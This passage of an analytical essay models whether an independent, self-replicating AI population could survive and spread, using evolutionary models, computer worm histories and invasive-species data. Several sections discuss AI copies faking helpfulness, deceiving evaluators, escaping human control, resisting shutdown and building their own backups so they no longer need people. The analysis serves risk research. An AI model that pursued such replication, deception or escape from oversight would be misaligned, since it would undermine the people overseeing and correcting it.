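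The same opponent also guessed that a serious attempt to slow AI development might be perhaps 20 percent less likely to work if powerful AIs were loose in the world. Such an effect is plausible, because companies and governments might resume development to defend themselves. The independent population would then have affected the course of AI while holding almost none of the computing power, and its share would shrink again as company-run AI resumed growing.

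Independent AI could also have the opposite effect on politics. In a variant of the scenario *AI 2027*, self-replicating AIs spread from the middle of 2026 and cause one crisis after another, which creates lasting political support for cooperation between the great powers. The scenario is a story, not evidence of what governments would do, and AI development in it speeds up rapidly. But if such cooperation ever did lead to a slowdown, independent AI would be one of the reasons for it, and governments would be unlikely to leave the agents alone for the 13 years they would need.

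## Would evolution make the population more independent and faster growing?

All of these comparisons treated the independent population's way of working as fixed, but copies will differ. Some may find cheaper hosts or recover from a crash without help. If their own copies inherit these abilities, the population's average growth rate will rise. A population that fails the invasion test today could therefore pass it later if its growth rate improves before the last copy stops, which biologists call evolutionary rescue.

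Suppose there are 10,000 copies, and each starts new copies at a rate of 5 percent a month and stops running at a rate of 10 percent a month. The population shrinks by about 5 percent a month and starts roughly 10,000 more copies before it dies out. Suppose also that one new copy in 10,000 has a change that triples the rate at which it starts others. Each copy with this change has a one in three chance of producing a line of descendants that lasts, so the population has about a 28 percent chance of escaping extinction. That chance would be only 0.3 percent if the population started with a hundred copies, while escape would be almost certain if it started with a million.

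The rescued line would grow by about 80 percent a year. That is fast enough to increase its share of world income, but not its share of computing power, because total computing power triples every year. Rescue also requires a variant that can grow. If one line shrinks by 10 percent a month and another by 5 percent, the second will take over the population, but both will eventually die out.

### Helpfulness as insurance

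Whether a population becomes more independent depends on what it still needs from people. Lo and Zhao model one such need, repair after a failure, and ask when selection would favor AI that helps people, given that helping takes resources the AI could have used to make more copies.

Lo and Zhao's population consists of lineages, each a set of copies that share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. In a normal generation, a "self-directed" copy, which keeps all its resources for itself, leaves m copies. A helpful copy spends a fraction e of its resources on a service to people, so it leaves fewer.

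In a fraction p of generations, a shock such as a power failure or a flaw in the weights hits every copy in the lineage at once. People then restore each helpful copy with probability t and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − t. If t is 1, they restore every helpful copy and no self-directed ones, and if t is one half, they are equally likely to restore either kind. Each copy people restore leaves H copies. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, which adds A copies for each existing one.

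| Type of copy | Growth factor in a normal generation | Average growth factor in a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | m(1 − e) | tH + A |
| Self-directed | m | (1 − t)H + A |

The model does not specify who owns the AI. If a company runs it, the firm's engineers or customers could do the restoring. An independent population would have to rely on hosts or sympathizers, who have no contract that obliges them to help.

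Suppose a shock occurs in 2 percent of generations and the cost of helping is 10 percent, with perfect targeting and no self-restoration. For illustration, let m be 1.5 and H be 1. The long-run growth factor is a geometric mean, as with the earlier shared shocks.

| Helpful share of the lineage | Normal generation | Shock | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | Extinct at the first shock |
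| 5% | 1.49 | 0.05 | 1.394 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 1.413 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 0.50 | 1.395 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.342 |

The lineage in which a fifth of copies help people grows fastest overall. Helping people slows its growth by 2 percent in normal times, but in return people save a fifth of the lineage when a shock hits.

### How accurate and how dependent?

Both of Lo and Zhao's thresholds come from asking whether a lineage with no helpful copies would gain from having a few. Changing a small fraction of its copies from self-directed to helpful reduces normal growth in proportion to e. In a shock, each changed copy gains (2t − 1)H, compared with the (1 − t)H + A that it would have left anyway. After weighting each effect by how often it occurs, the change raises long-run growth if:

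p × (2t − 1)H/[(1 − t)H + A] > (1 − p)e

If the lineage can't restore itself, A is zero, and the condition gives a minimum accuracy:

t > [p + (1 − p)e]/[2p + (1 − p)e]

With perfect targeting, t is 1, and the condition gives a maximum for self-restoration compared with human restoration:

A/H < p/[(1 − p)e]

In the worked case, the minimum accuracy is 85.5 percent. The maximum for A/H is about 0.20, so helpfulness disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people could restore it, no matter how accurate people are. The next table shows the helpful share that maximizes growth for other combinations.

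| Targeting accuracy | A/H = 0 | A/H = 0.05 | A/H = 0.10 | A/H = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results assume that copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't, which is a strong assumption for copies that run the same file. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, where all copies do the same thing in each generation. A lineage then can't be protected by having a few helpful copies, and selection favors either full helpfulness or none. In the worked case, selection disfavors full helpfulness even when self-restoration is only 0.6 percent as good as human restoration.

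People can also reward helpful copies in normal times. If the reward covers the cost of helping, selection favors full helpfulness without insurance. At 90 percent accuracy and a cost of 10 percent, the reward must be at least 12.5 percent of what a copy normally produces. Customers who pay for good work already provide such a reward, so the insurance argument matters mainly for unpaid help.

### Does needing people keep the population small?

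The size of the population is a separate question from whether it is helpful or self-directed, since either kind of lineage can be small or shrinking. Suppose people can restore at most 1,000 copies after a shock, however many there were before, and the AI can't restore itself. Suppose also that a shock comes every 20 generations on average and that the population grows by 50 percent in each normal generation. Then 1,000 copies become about 2.2 million after 19 normal generations, and the next shock cuts them back to at most 1,000.

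A population that keeps returning to 1,000 copies makes up a shrinking share of a growing economy in the long run, but it could become very large for a while. It has a 13 percent chance of going 40 generations without a shock, which would turn 1,000 copies into 11 billion if they never ran short of chips or customers.

The limit can disappear if the AI restores even a few copies itself. Lo and Zhao show that the population can grow without bound if its long-run growth rate would be positive with no human help at all:

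p ln A + (1 − p) ln m > 0

If shocks occur in 5 percent of generations, the amount of self-restoration this takes depends heavily on growth in normal times. The last column gives the higher level of self-restoration that the population needs to gain share.

| Growth in a normal generation | Copies the AI must save in a shock to grow without help | To gain share in an economy growing 3% per generation |
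|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 71% |
| 10% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

Dependence on human repair therefore seriously limits a slow-growing population but barely limits a fast-growing one. A population that grows by 50% in each normal generation needs to save only about one copy in 2,200.

The population's share of computing power also depends on the length of a generation. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the AI saves half its copies in a shock and grows by half in normal times, so it could grow by about 42 percent per generation without help. If total computing power triples every year, the AI would lose share with yearly generations but gain it with quarterly ones, because it would then grow about fourfold a year.

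Human help isn't necessarily scarce, since a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as ten. Lo and Zhao also consider this case, with repair quality depending on the number of people. They assume that helpful AI makes the human population grow and self-directed AI makes it shrink. In their model, AI that can't restore itself can't drive the human population to zero, because with fewer people, repairs get worse and the AI loses more in each shock. In one simulation, the AI grew, the human population fell, the AI collapsed, and the human population recovered.

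The outcome is less certain when the AI can restore itself well enough to grow alone. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, changing only the timing of shocks. In 52 percent of them, helpfulness rose high enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. Lo and Zhao assumed how much harm each self-directed copy does to people, so this figure isn't an estimate of human prospects.

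### Losing the need for people

A lineage could spend on its own backups instead of on helping people. In the worked case, spending 1 percent of output on help gets people to restore 10 percent of the copies. Once spending 1 percent on backups saves more copies than that, selection favors spending only on backups. The lineage still spends about 2 percent of its output on insurance, but people no longer benefit from it. The change is abrupt because whichever form of insurance saves more copies per dollar completely replaces the other.

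Growth alone can have the same effect. If people can restore 1,000 copies and the population is a million, each copy has very little chance of being restored. In Lo and Zhao's simulation where the AI saves half of its copies itself, helpfulness would stop being worthwhile above about 970 copies. If the AI could save only 3 copies in 10,000, the threshold would be about 1.6 million. In the second case, shocks repeatedly push the population back below the threshold, so helpfulness returns from time to time.

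People may also stop checking which copies deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who never check still benefit from helpful AI. In the worked case, if some people target help perfectly and the rest restore copies at random, at least 71 percent must target for any helpfulness to survive. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who make the effort become rarer until nobody targets. If they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, targeting can persist, but only once enough people already do it.

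In the model, careful people lose ground by having fewer descendants. This is the least convincing part as a forecast, because a firm can stop paying for checks next month without waiting for a new generation. Institutions can increase checking just as quickly. A cloud provider could check agents once for thousands of customers and add the cost to the rent, which would make free riding much less of a problem.

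Restrictions on replication can also push AI toward independence. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people slows a copy's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness slows it by 15 percent, and replicating outside human control slows it by 20 percent. People misjudge one copy in ten and penalize those they judge to be self-directed. Helpful copies grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent of a copy's growth. If the penalty is weaker, copies grow faster by ignoring it. If it is stronger, fakers grow fastest, because honest copies are sometimes penalized by mistake. If escaping human control slowed growth by 15 percent and faking slowed it by 20, the strongest penalties would favor escape instead.

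### Wild or domesticated?

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favor AIs over humans. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that their differences affect how many copies they leave, and that copies inherit those differences. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. Companies and governments will adopt whatever agents help them beat their rivals, and he thinks these agents will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. For instance, an agent that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it. As people hand over more decisions, they lose the ability to choose a different kind of agent.

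In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is still domesticated by that test, because developers decide which models to train, copy and release.

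Hendrycks expects competition to make AI more dangerous, but Boudry and Friederich note that aviation became safer in a competitive market. Passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards, and accidents were expensive for airlines. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its designers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft. But breeders got most of the traits they wanted without understanding genetics, though they occasionally produced a poisonous potato.

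An AI that knew what its developers were selecting for could hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a reason to hide already has selfish aims, so deception can't explain where those aims first came from. This is a fair point about origins, but selfish aims that arose by accident in one model could still spread if developers didn't notice them.

The comparison with breeding is strongest for company-run AI. But domestication wouldn't prevent such AI from gaining a large share of the economy. People and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, and livestock became so common because they are useful to the people who control their breeding. AI that firms buy could spread in the same way.

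By the same test, an independent population has already gone feral. In that case, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of unsupervised competition would probably favor AI that resists being switched off. They add that capable AIs might plan their own changes instead of leaving them to chance. Evolution might then no longer be blind, but the population could also grow faster, since its members could deliberately look for cheaper hosts and better backups.

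### Designers work faster than selection

Selection that works in small steps changes a population slowly. Lo and Zhao simulate what happens after people stop controlling which AIs may replicate. In their three cases, the population typically needed between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to the behavior that selection favored. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is very roughly 300 to 1,350 years. If a programmer could add automatic backups to an agent in weeks, deliberate design should matter far more than selection for as long as anyone is designing AI.

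I find this objection convincing about the speed of change, but it doesn't settle the direction. Developers have good commercial reasons to make agents more independent. A customer would rather buy an agent that restarts itself after a crash, moves to another provider during an outage and stays within its budget than one that needs an engineer on call. Firms that sell such agents would gain customers, and other firms would copy them. Designers would then raise A without wanting a self-replicating population, much as variants spread in Ely and Szentes's model without any buyer wanting them.

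An independent population could inherit these features through open or stolen weights and software. Suppose it earns 10 percent more than its running costs, pays one month's rent to start each new copy, and loses 12 percent of its copies a month. It would shrink by 2 percent a month. If automatic recovery saved half the copies it would have lost, it would grow by 4 percent a month instead. Automatic recovery helps a company's agents less, because engineers would have restarted most of them anyway. It therefore improves the population's position relative to its rivals, while a better model available to everyone might not.

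Automatic recovery helps after a software crash, but much less after a provider bans the population's accounts, because the agents then need somewhere else to run. Developers can also design agents to be less independent, for example by making them stop unless their owners renew a license. Whether developers do this probably depends more on customers, insurers and regulators than on anything in the evolutionary models.

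### When AI designs its successors

AI may eventually do much of this design work itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces the small random mutations of biology with a branching tree of programs. Each program designs its successors, which may have little in common with it, and each possible design has a fixed probability. People can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power to give its successors, and that amount is the program's fitness. The model therefore describes an AI population that still depends on people for its chips.

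Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. A program might design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, until fitness approaches zero. Long-run success depends on a lineage's average growth over many generations, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose one program multiplies by 1.3 in every generation and designs successors exactly like itself. Another multiplies by only 0.9 at first, but all its successors multiply by 1.5. The second lineage overtakes the first in the fourth generation, although someone who measured only its first generation would have expected it to disappear.

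An independent population, with no investors to carry it through a weak generation, would need designs that were profitable at nearly every step.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level any reachable design can offer if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the program that made it and only ever reproduces itself. For example, suppose a program multiplies by 1.2 per generation, and one in ten of its successors is a locked copy. The others, and all their descendants, multiply by only 0.8. Locked copies make up most of the population by the seventh generation, and average fitness climbs back toward 1.2.

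The theorem doesn't establish how high the best reachable fitness is. If the best design multiplies by 1.1 per generation while the economy multiplies by 1.2, the population will still lose share after reaching that design. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of poor designs can keep appearing even with locked copies.

Harris also warns about letting human judgment decide which AIs reproduce. Suppose an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving its evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently and the conditions for convergence hold, selection maximizes both. Suppose an honest lineage has a fitness of 1, and an equally able lineage gains another 0.3 by deception. If they started at the same size, the deceptive lineage would be almost 14 times as large after ten generations.

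He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though AIs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the test. Automated tests can also be much less accurate than people, as happened with the automated judge in the freelance test. Income isn't a fully objective measure either, because an agent that convinces a customer that bad work is good still gets paid.

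The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs can't change their designs in response to people or competitors. Both omissions matter because a population trying to become independent would communicate and adapt its designs.

### What data could test these models?

None of these models uses measurements of real AI populations. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. Selection favored as much helpfulness as the human population would need in only 2.4 percent of the combinations. This rose to 36 percent when people also gave helpful copies a reward of 20 percent in normal times. Lo and Zhao warn against reading these fractions as probabilities. Companies that run large numbers of agents could collect much better data.

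| Quantity | Data that could estimate it |
|---|---|
| Frequency of shared shocks | Dates of outages, account bans and model withdrawals that stopped a whole lineage |
| Restoration by people and by agents | Logs of who or what restarted each agent after an outage |
| Accuracy of targeting | Audits of the agents that people restored and those they left off |
| Cost of helping | Earnings of the same agent with and without an unpaid service |
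| Inheritance | The same behavioral tests on a model and on the successors it helped design |
| Human control of reproduction | Fraction of new copies that a person approved |

The frequency of shocks will be the hardest to estimate. Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that fits their definition, and they use a range of 0.1 to 5 percent of generations. With a cost of helping of 10 percent and perfect targeting, helpfulness disappears when self-restoration reaches 1 percent of human restoration at the low end of that range and 53 percent at the high end. If the true frequency were 2 percent and a generation lasted three months, someone who watched one lineage for ten years would have a 45 percent chance of seeing no shock. Watching many lineages would help, but less if they all rented from the same few cloud providers.

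## How have other small, fast-growing populations fared?

Nobody has measured a population of self-replicating AI, but people have recorded many other things that started out rare and multiplied. Computer viruses are the closest to independent AI, because they are programs that copy themselves onto machines without the owners' permission.

### Viruses that stayed rare

Researchers at IBM tracked virus incidents on several hundred thousand office PCs for six years. By 1995, thousands of viruses existed for DOS, then the usual PC operating system, but fewer than 10 percent of them had turned up in a real incident in the sample (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995, *Computer Viruses*). Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the final year's incidents, and most of the hundred or so others appeared only once. Even the most common viruses reached only a small percentage of computers, and took months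 or years to do so.

The researchers' models resemble the birth-death process, except that room can run out. An infected machine passes the virus on at rate b, and somebody finds and removes the infection at rate d. Contact with a machine that already has the virus adds nothing. In the simplest version, if x is the infected fraction of all machines, infections grow at the rate b(1 − x) − d, which falls to zero when:

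x = 1 − d/b

A computer virus dies out if infected machines pass it on at a lower rate than they are cured. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, give this threshold as part of the reason most viruses never appeared in real incidents. A virus that spreads at five times the cure rate levels off at 80 percent of machines.

The formula is a weaker explanation for the viruses that did spread. To settle at 1 percent of machines, a virus would need b to exceed d by almost exactly 1 percent, and it would be odd for several viruses to meet that condition. Kephart and White suggest that levels stayed low in well-run businesses because staff who found one infected machine also checked the machines around it, so each discovery could remove several infections. Similarly, a cloud provider that found one account run by an independent AI population could look for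 others that paid from the same wallet.

The viruses' spread was also slower than exponential. People mostly swapped disks with the same few colleagues, so an infected PC soon had few uninfected contacts left. AI agents would have a similar problem if they found all their customers through existing customers, but not if they could advertise to the whole internet.

Changes in ordinary computers mainly determined which viruses were common worldwide, and antivirus software had surprisingly little effect. File viruses attach themselves to program files, while startup viruses sit in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. File viruses fell from about half of all incidents to around a tenth within a few years, although antivirus programs could detect both kinds. White and colleagues found that Windows often wouldn't start on a PC with a file virus in its memory, so the owner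 had to clean the machine to use it, whether or not they knew why it had failed. Most startup viruses let Windows run normally, so people left them alone. The researchers had correctly predicted in 1994 that startup viruses would keep spreading while file viruses declined.

Other viruses died out because the technology they depended on fell out of use. The Brain virus needed computers that people started from floppy disks, and it faded as hard disks became standard. The Stoned virus, once the most common in the world, depended on a size of disk that became obsolete. An AI population could likewise collapse because a provider retired a model or a payment service changed its login procedure. However, a capable agent might be able to adapt to such a change, unlike a 1990s virus, which could not rewrite itself for a new disk drive.

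Reports of a population can also jump when the population hasn't grown. News stories in early 1992 predicted that the Michelangelo virus would destroy the data on hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on March 6. White and colleagues estimated that it would ruin about as many hard disks that day as ordinary hardware failures would. But so many people checked their computers that reports of all viruses reached record levels, and another virus, Stoned, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports of stray AI agents could likewise surge after a famous incident because more people are looking for them.

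### Worms that ran out of machines

A worm spreads over a network without anyone swapping a disk or running an infected program. The first version of the Code Red worm, in July 2001, spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of internet addresses in the same order. In a second version, which appeared a week later, each copy generated its own list. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy's *Code-Red*. The two versions were otherwise identical, so a test of the first would have been a very poor guide to how fast the second would spread.

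Slammer spread far faster in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The last row of the table assumes very roughly 125 million computers on the internet in mid-2001 and 170 million in early 2003.

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
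| Machines infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Time taken | Under 14 hours | 10 minutes for over 90% of vulnerable machines |
| Share of all computers on the internet | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The Slammer worm multiplied about 260 times as fast as the Code Red worm but apparently reached only about a fifth as many machines. Each worm could infect only computers running the faulty software it exploited, so faster growth let it reach those computers sooner but didn't increase their number. Slammer therefore infected most of the vulnerable machines within minutes but remained on a tiny share of the internet's computers.

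Slammer also slowed its own growth, because after about three minutes its copies were competing with each other for network capacity (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*). Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour. That relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The researchers warn that if the worm had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, many of the infected machines might never have been found.

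The Code Red worm shows how a pool of vulnerable machines can shrink. Its growth was already slowing when its programming stopped it from spreading at midnight on July 19. The programming let it start again on August 1, and by the end of that day the second outbreak had reached about 275,000 machines, although new infections had been slowing since late afternoon because few vulnerable machines were left. Moore and colleagues think the second outbreak was smaller than the first because owners had installed the repair. Even so, most owners waited until the second outbreak, after which the share of machines repaired rose from 32 to 64 percent.

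Both worms infected nearly every machine vulnerable to them within a day, whereas vulnerable machines never become scarce in Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI that breaks into computers. Unlike these worms, an AI population might be able to discover new flaws and so find more machines to infect, but defenders with similar AI could look for the same flaws. The worms were also easier to overlook than a stolen AI chip would be, because they took only a little computing power from each victim.

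Counting AI agents by their accounts could mislead, as counting internet addresses did in the August outbreak. Over two weeks, two million addresses sent out the worm, but no more than about 143,000 were active in any ten minutes. Many computers received a new address each time they connected, so Moore and colleagues concluded that counting addresses grossly exaggerates the number of infected machines.

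### One in ten species, or one in two

In the 1990s, the ecologist Mark Williamson proposed the "tens rule", a rule of thumb that about one in ten introduced species establishes a lasting wild population and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. By this rule, about 1 percent of introduced species become pests.

Later studies found much higher rates. *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018) combined 102 tests of the rule and found no support for it. On average, about a quarter of plants and invertebrates and about half of vertebrates succeeded at each step. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) also found high rates for both groups. The last column of the table is approximate because it multiplies the success rates for the two steps.

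| Group | Introduced species that established | Established species that became invasive | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Plants and invertebrates | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| Birds | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Mammals | 79% | 63% | 50% |

The share of established foreign plants that become invasive also depends on the place. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used a database of more than 12,000 plant species. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary by the authors' research center, NE CASC, reports that between 17 and 25 percent of established foreign plants become invasive on average. The figure is as high as 33 percent on tropical islands and as low as 7.2 percent on some mainlands.

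People can improve a species' chances considerably. About 10 percent of introduced insect species establish themselves, compared with about 33 percent of those selected to control pests, according to the National Academies. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* cites a rate of 61 percent for species released to control weeds, and attributes it partly to the large numbers released. An AI population with a patient investor, or with enthusiasts who keep relaunching it, has a similar advantage over one that begins with a single escaped copy.

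Very small populations sometimes spread widely, though. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* describes how five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades. In the same article's data on birds, 744 of 1,466 introductions failed. The muskrats' range grew roughly with the square of time, because they could gain new territory only at its edge. Such growth slows in percentage terms, from 20 percent a year after ten years to 10 percent after twenty. AI copies can start wherever someone will rent them a chip, so distance should limit them much less.

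### Slow starts

Early estimates were low partly because invasions take time. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii since 1840. Only 5.3 percent had established themselves in the wild, but the rate was 31 percent among the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier, compared with 2.4 percent among the rest.

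Delay may not explain all of this difference, since nineteenth-century gardeners may have chosen hardier plants or planted each species more widely. But the pattern also appears in Australia, where 2,739 of 26,242 foreign plant species count as invasive. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* cites a prediction that another 5,907 will become weeds, which would raise the share of troublesome species from 10 to 33 percent without any new introductions.

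Some of the delay is only apparent, because a species that grows steadily from a handful of individuals may go unnoticed for decades. Similarly, a share that rises from a millionth looks flat at first on a chart with a linear scale. *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* mentions the Mediterranean fruit fly, which may have lived in California for more than 50 years before anyone found it in 1975. Other species probably do start to spread only after something changes, such as when the climate warms or an insect that pollinates them arrives.

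An AI population might likewise grow too slowly for anyone to notice, or just cover its costs until a better open model raised its earnings. So if it failed to spread in its first year or two, that would be weak evidence that it never could. The lengths of the delays in plants wouldn't apply to AI, because they depend on how quickly plants reproduce and habitats change. A software population could go through a hundred generations in the time a tree takes to produce one.

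Success in these studies also falls short of dominance. A plant counts as invasive if it spreads or does harm, though it may still make up a very small part of the plant life around it. A success rate of 25 or even 50 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often newcomers come to dominate.

### Do better firms take over their markets?

Firms are a closer comparison for AI that has to earn enough to cover its costs. Economists have tested whether more efficient firms gain market share, using large sets of company accounts, and found only a weak link. If the link were strong, the growth of an AI population would be fairly easy to predict from its costs and earnings.

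*Corporate performances and market selection* (Giulio Bottazzi and colleagues, 2010) examined French and Italian manufacturers. Firms differed widely in productivity, and the differences lasted for years, but a firm's productivity relative to its competitors explained only a few percent of the variation in growth. *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (Giovanni Dosi and colleagues, 2015) studied manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. It explained around 15 to 20 percent of the variation in growth, mostly with changes in a firm's productivity rather than its level.

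If productivity explains 4 percent of the variation in growth, and both follow a bell curve, the more productive of two randomly chosen firms grows faster about 56 percent of the time. If it explains 18 percent, the figure is about 64 percent. Even these figures may overstate the effect of productivity on growth, because growth can also raise measured productivity. For example, a firm that wins a large order usually sells more per worker that year.

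This evidence doesn't contradict the replicator equation, which is only arithmetic when g and r are measured growth rates. The equation becomes unreliable when a modeler substitutes productivity or profit for growth. Owners may spend their profits or see no further customers to win, and a less efficient competitor may borrow enough to expand anyway. If an AI population put its whole surplus into copies, its growth would follow its profit more closely than most firms' growth does, as long as it could find work for the copies.

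A weak link in any one year can still matter over a long period. Suppose one firm has a lasting growth advantage of 2 percentage points a year over another, while luck changes the gap by around 20 points a year. The better firm has a 54 percent chance of being ahead after one year, 69 percent after 25 years and 84 percent after a century. But few firms stay better than their competitors for that long. Dosi and colleagues also found that industries became more productive mainly because existing firms improved, and much less because better firms took business from worse ones. If competitors can copy a good method, they may do so before its inventor can take over the market.

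The French and Italian records mostly leave out firms with fewer than about 20 employees, so they provide little evidence about the stage at which a population of a few AI copies would be most likely to fail.

### Technologies that replaced older ones

New technologies sometimes replace old ones almost completely. In the best-known study of this process, *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971), John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric collected 17 cases, such as detergent replacing soap and synthetic fibers replacing natural ones. They found that the logarithm of f/(1 − f), where f is the new product's share of the combined market, rose over time in a nearly straight line. A constant growth advantage over the old product would produce a straight line.

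Fisher and Pry measured how fast a product spreads by the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its market, which is 4.4 divided by its yearly growth advantage. Detergent took a little under nine years in the United States, which implies a growth advantage of about 0.5 a year. At that rate, a product would need 27 years to go from a millionth of its market to half. Synthetic rubber was on course to take almost 60 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, and at its rate a product would need about 180 years to go from a millionth to half.

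The regularity depends on which cases Fisher and Pry chose. All 17 substitutions were complete or well advanced when they studied them. Suppose 100 new products each reach 3 percent of their markets, and 30 then replace the old product while 70 stall. A study of only those 30 would find 30 smooth curves, but it could not show how likely a product at 3 percent was to replace the old one. Fisher and Pry assumed that a substitution would run to completion once it had reached a few percent.

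That assumption has not held up well. Nuclear power passed a few percent of the world's electricity in the 1970s, peaked at around 17 percent in the 1990s, and has since fallen to about 9 percent. Synthetic rubber, one of the original 17, has never fully replaced natural rubber, which still supplies over two fifths of the world's rubber, partly because it performs better in heavy-duty tires.

The comparison is most useful for AI that firms buy. Customers could adopt one type of AI along a similar curve, and its early growth would then be a fair guide to how fast it was gaining, but not to where the gains would end. An independent AI population would have to persuade the same customers without a company to offer support or accept blame, and none of the 17 products was sold that way.

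### Takeover or a small niche

Across these cases, how fast a population grew while rare was a poor guide to its final share. Slammer grew fastest but ended with 0.04 percent of the internet, while synthetic fibers took decades and won much of the textile market. The difference was mostly in how much of the total each could use, since synthetic fibers could go into almost anything people made from cotton or wool, but Slammer could run only on one company's database software.

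How others responded mattered nearly as much. Soap makers could not make soap work as well as detergent, and many switched to selling detergent. Firms facing a more productive competitor could often catch up, and network administrators could repair the flaw that let a worm in. Conditions could also change for unrelated reasons, as they did for Brain and Stoned. An AI population with many saleable skills is more like a synthetic fiber in its range of uses, but more like an ordinary firm in how easily others can catch up, because its competitors can run the same models.

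These records suggest very different probabilities for AI. The tens rule suggests 1 percent, introduced mammals suggest 50 percent, and Fisher and Pry's assumption suggests near certainty for anything that gets past the first few percent. The figures also describe different events, since the tens rule is about species becoming pests, while Fisher and Pry's assumption is about products replacing a single competitor. Each figure also leaves out many failures. Botanists may never have recorded a plant that died in its first winter, and a product that nobody bought has no substitution curve.

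Estimating a usable success rate for independent AI would require a list of attempts as well as successes, and no such list exists. The populations in these records also differed from independent AI in ways that could matter a great deal in either direction. Muskrats could not buy more habitat, and Code Red could not pay for servers when it ran out of vulnerable ones. But neither had to compete with companies that owned millions of chips and could run a better version of the same thing.
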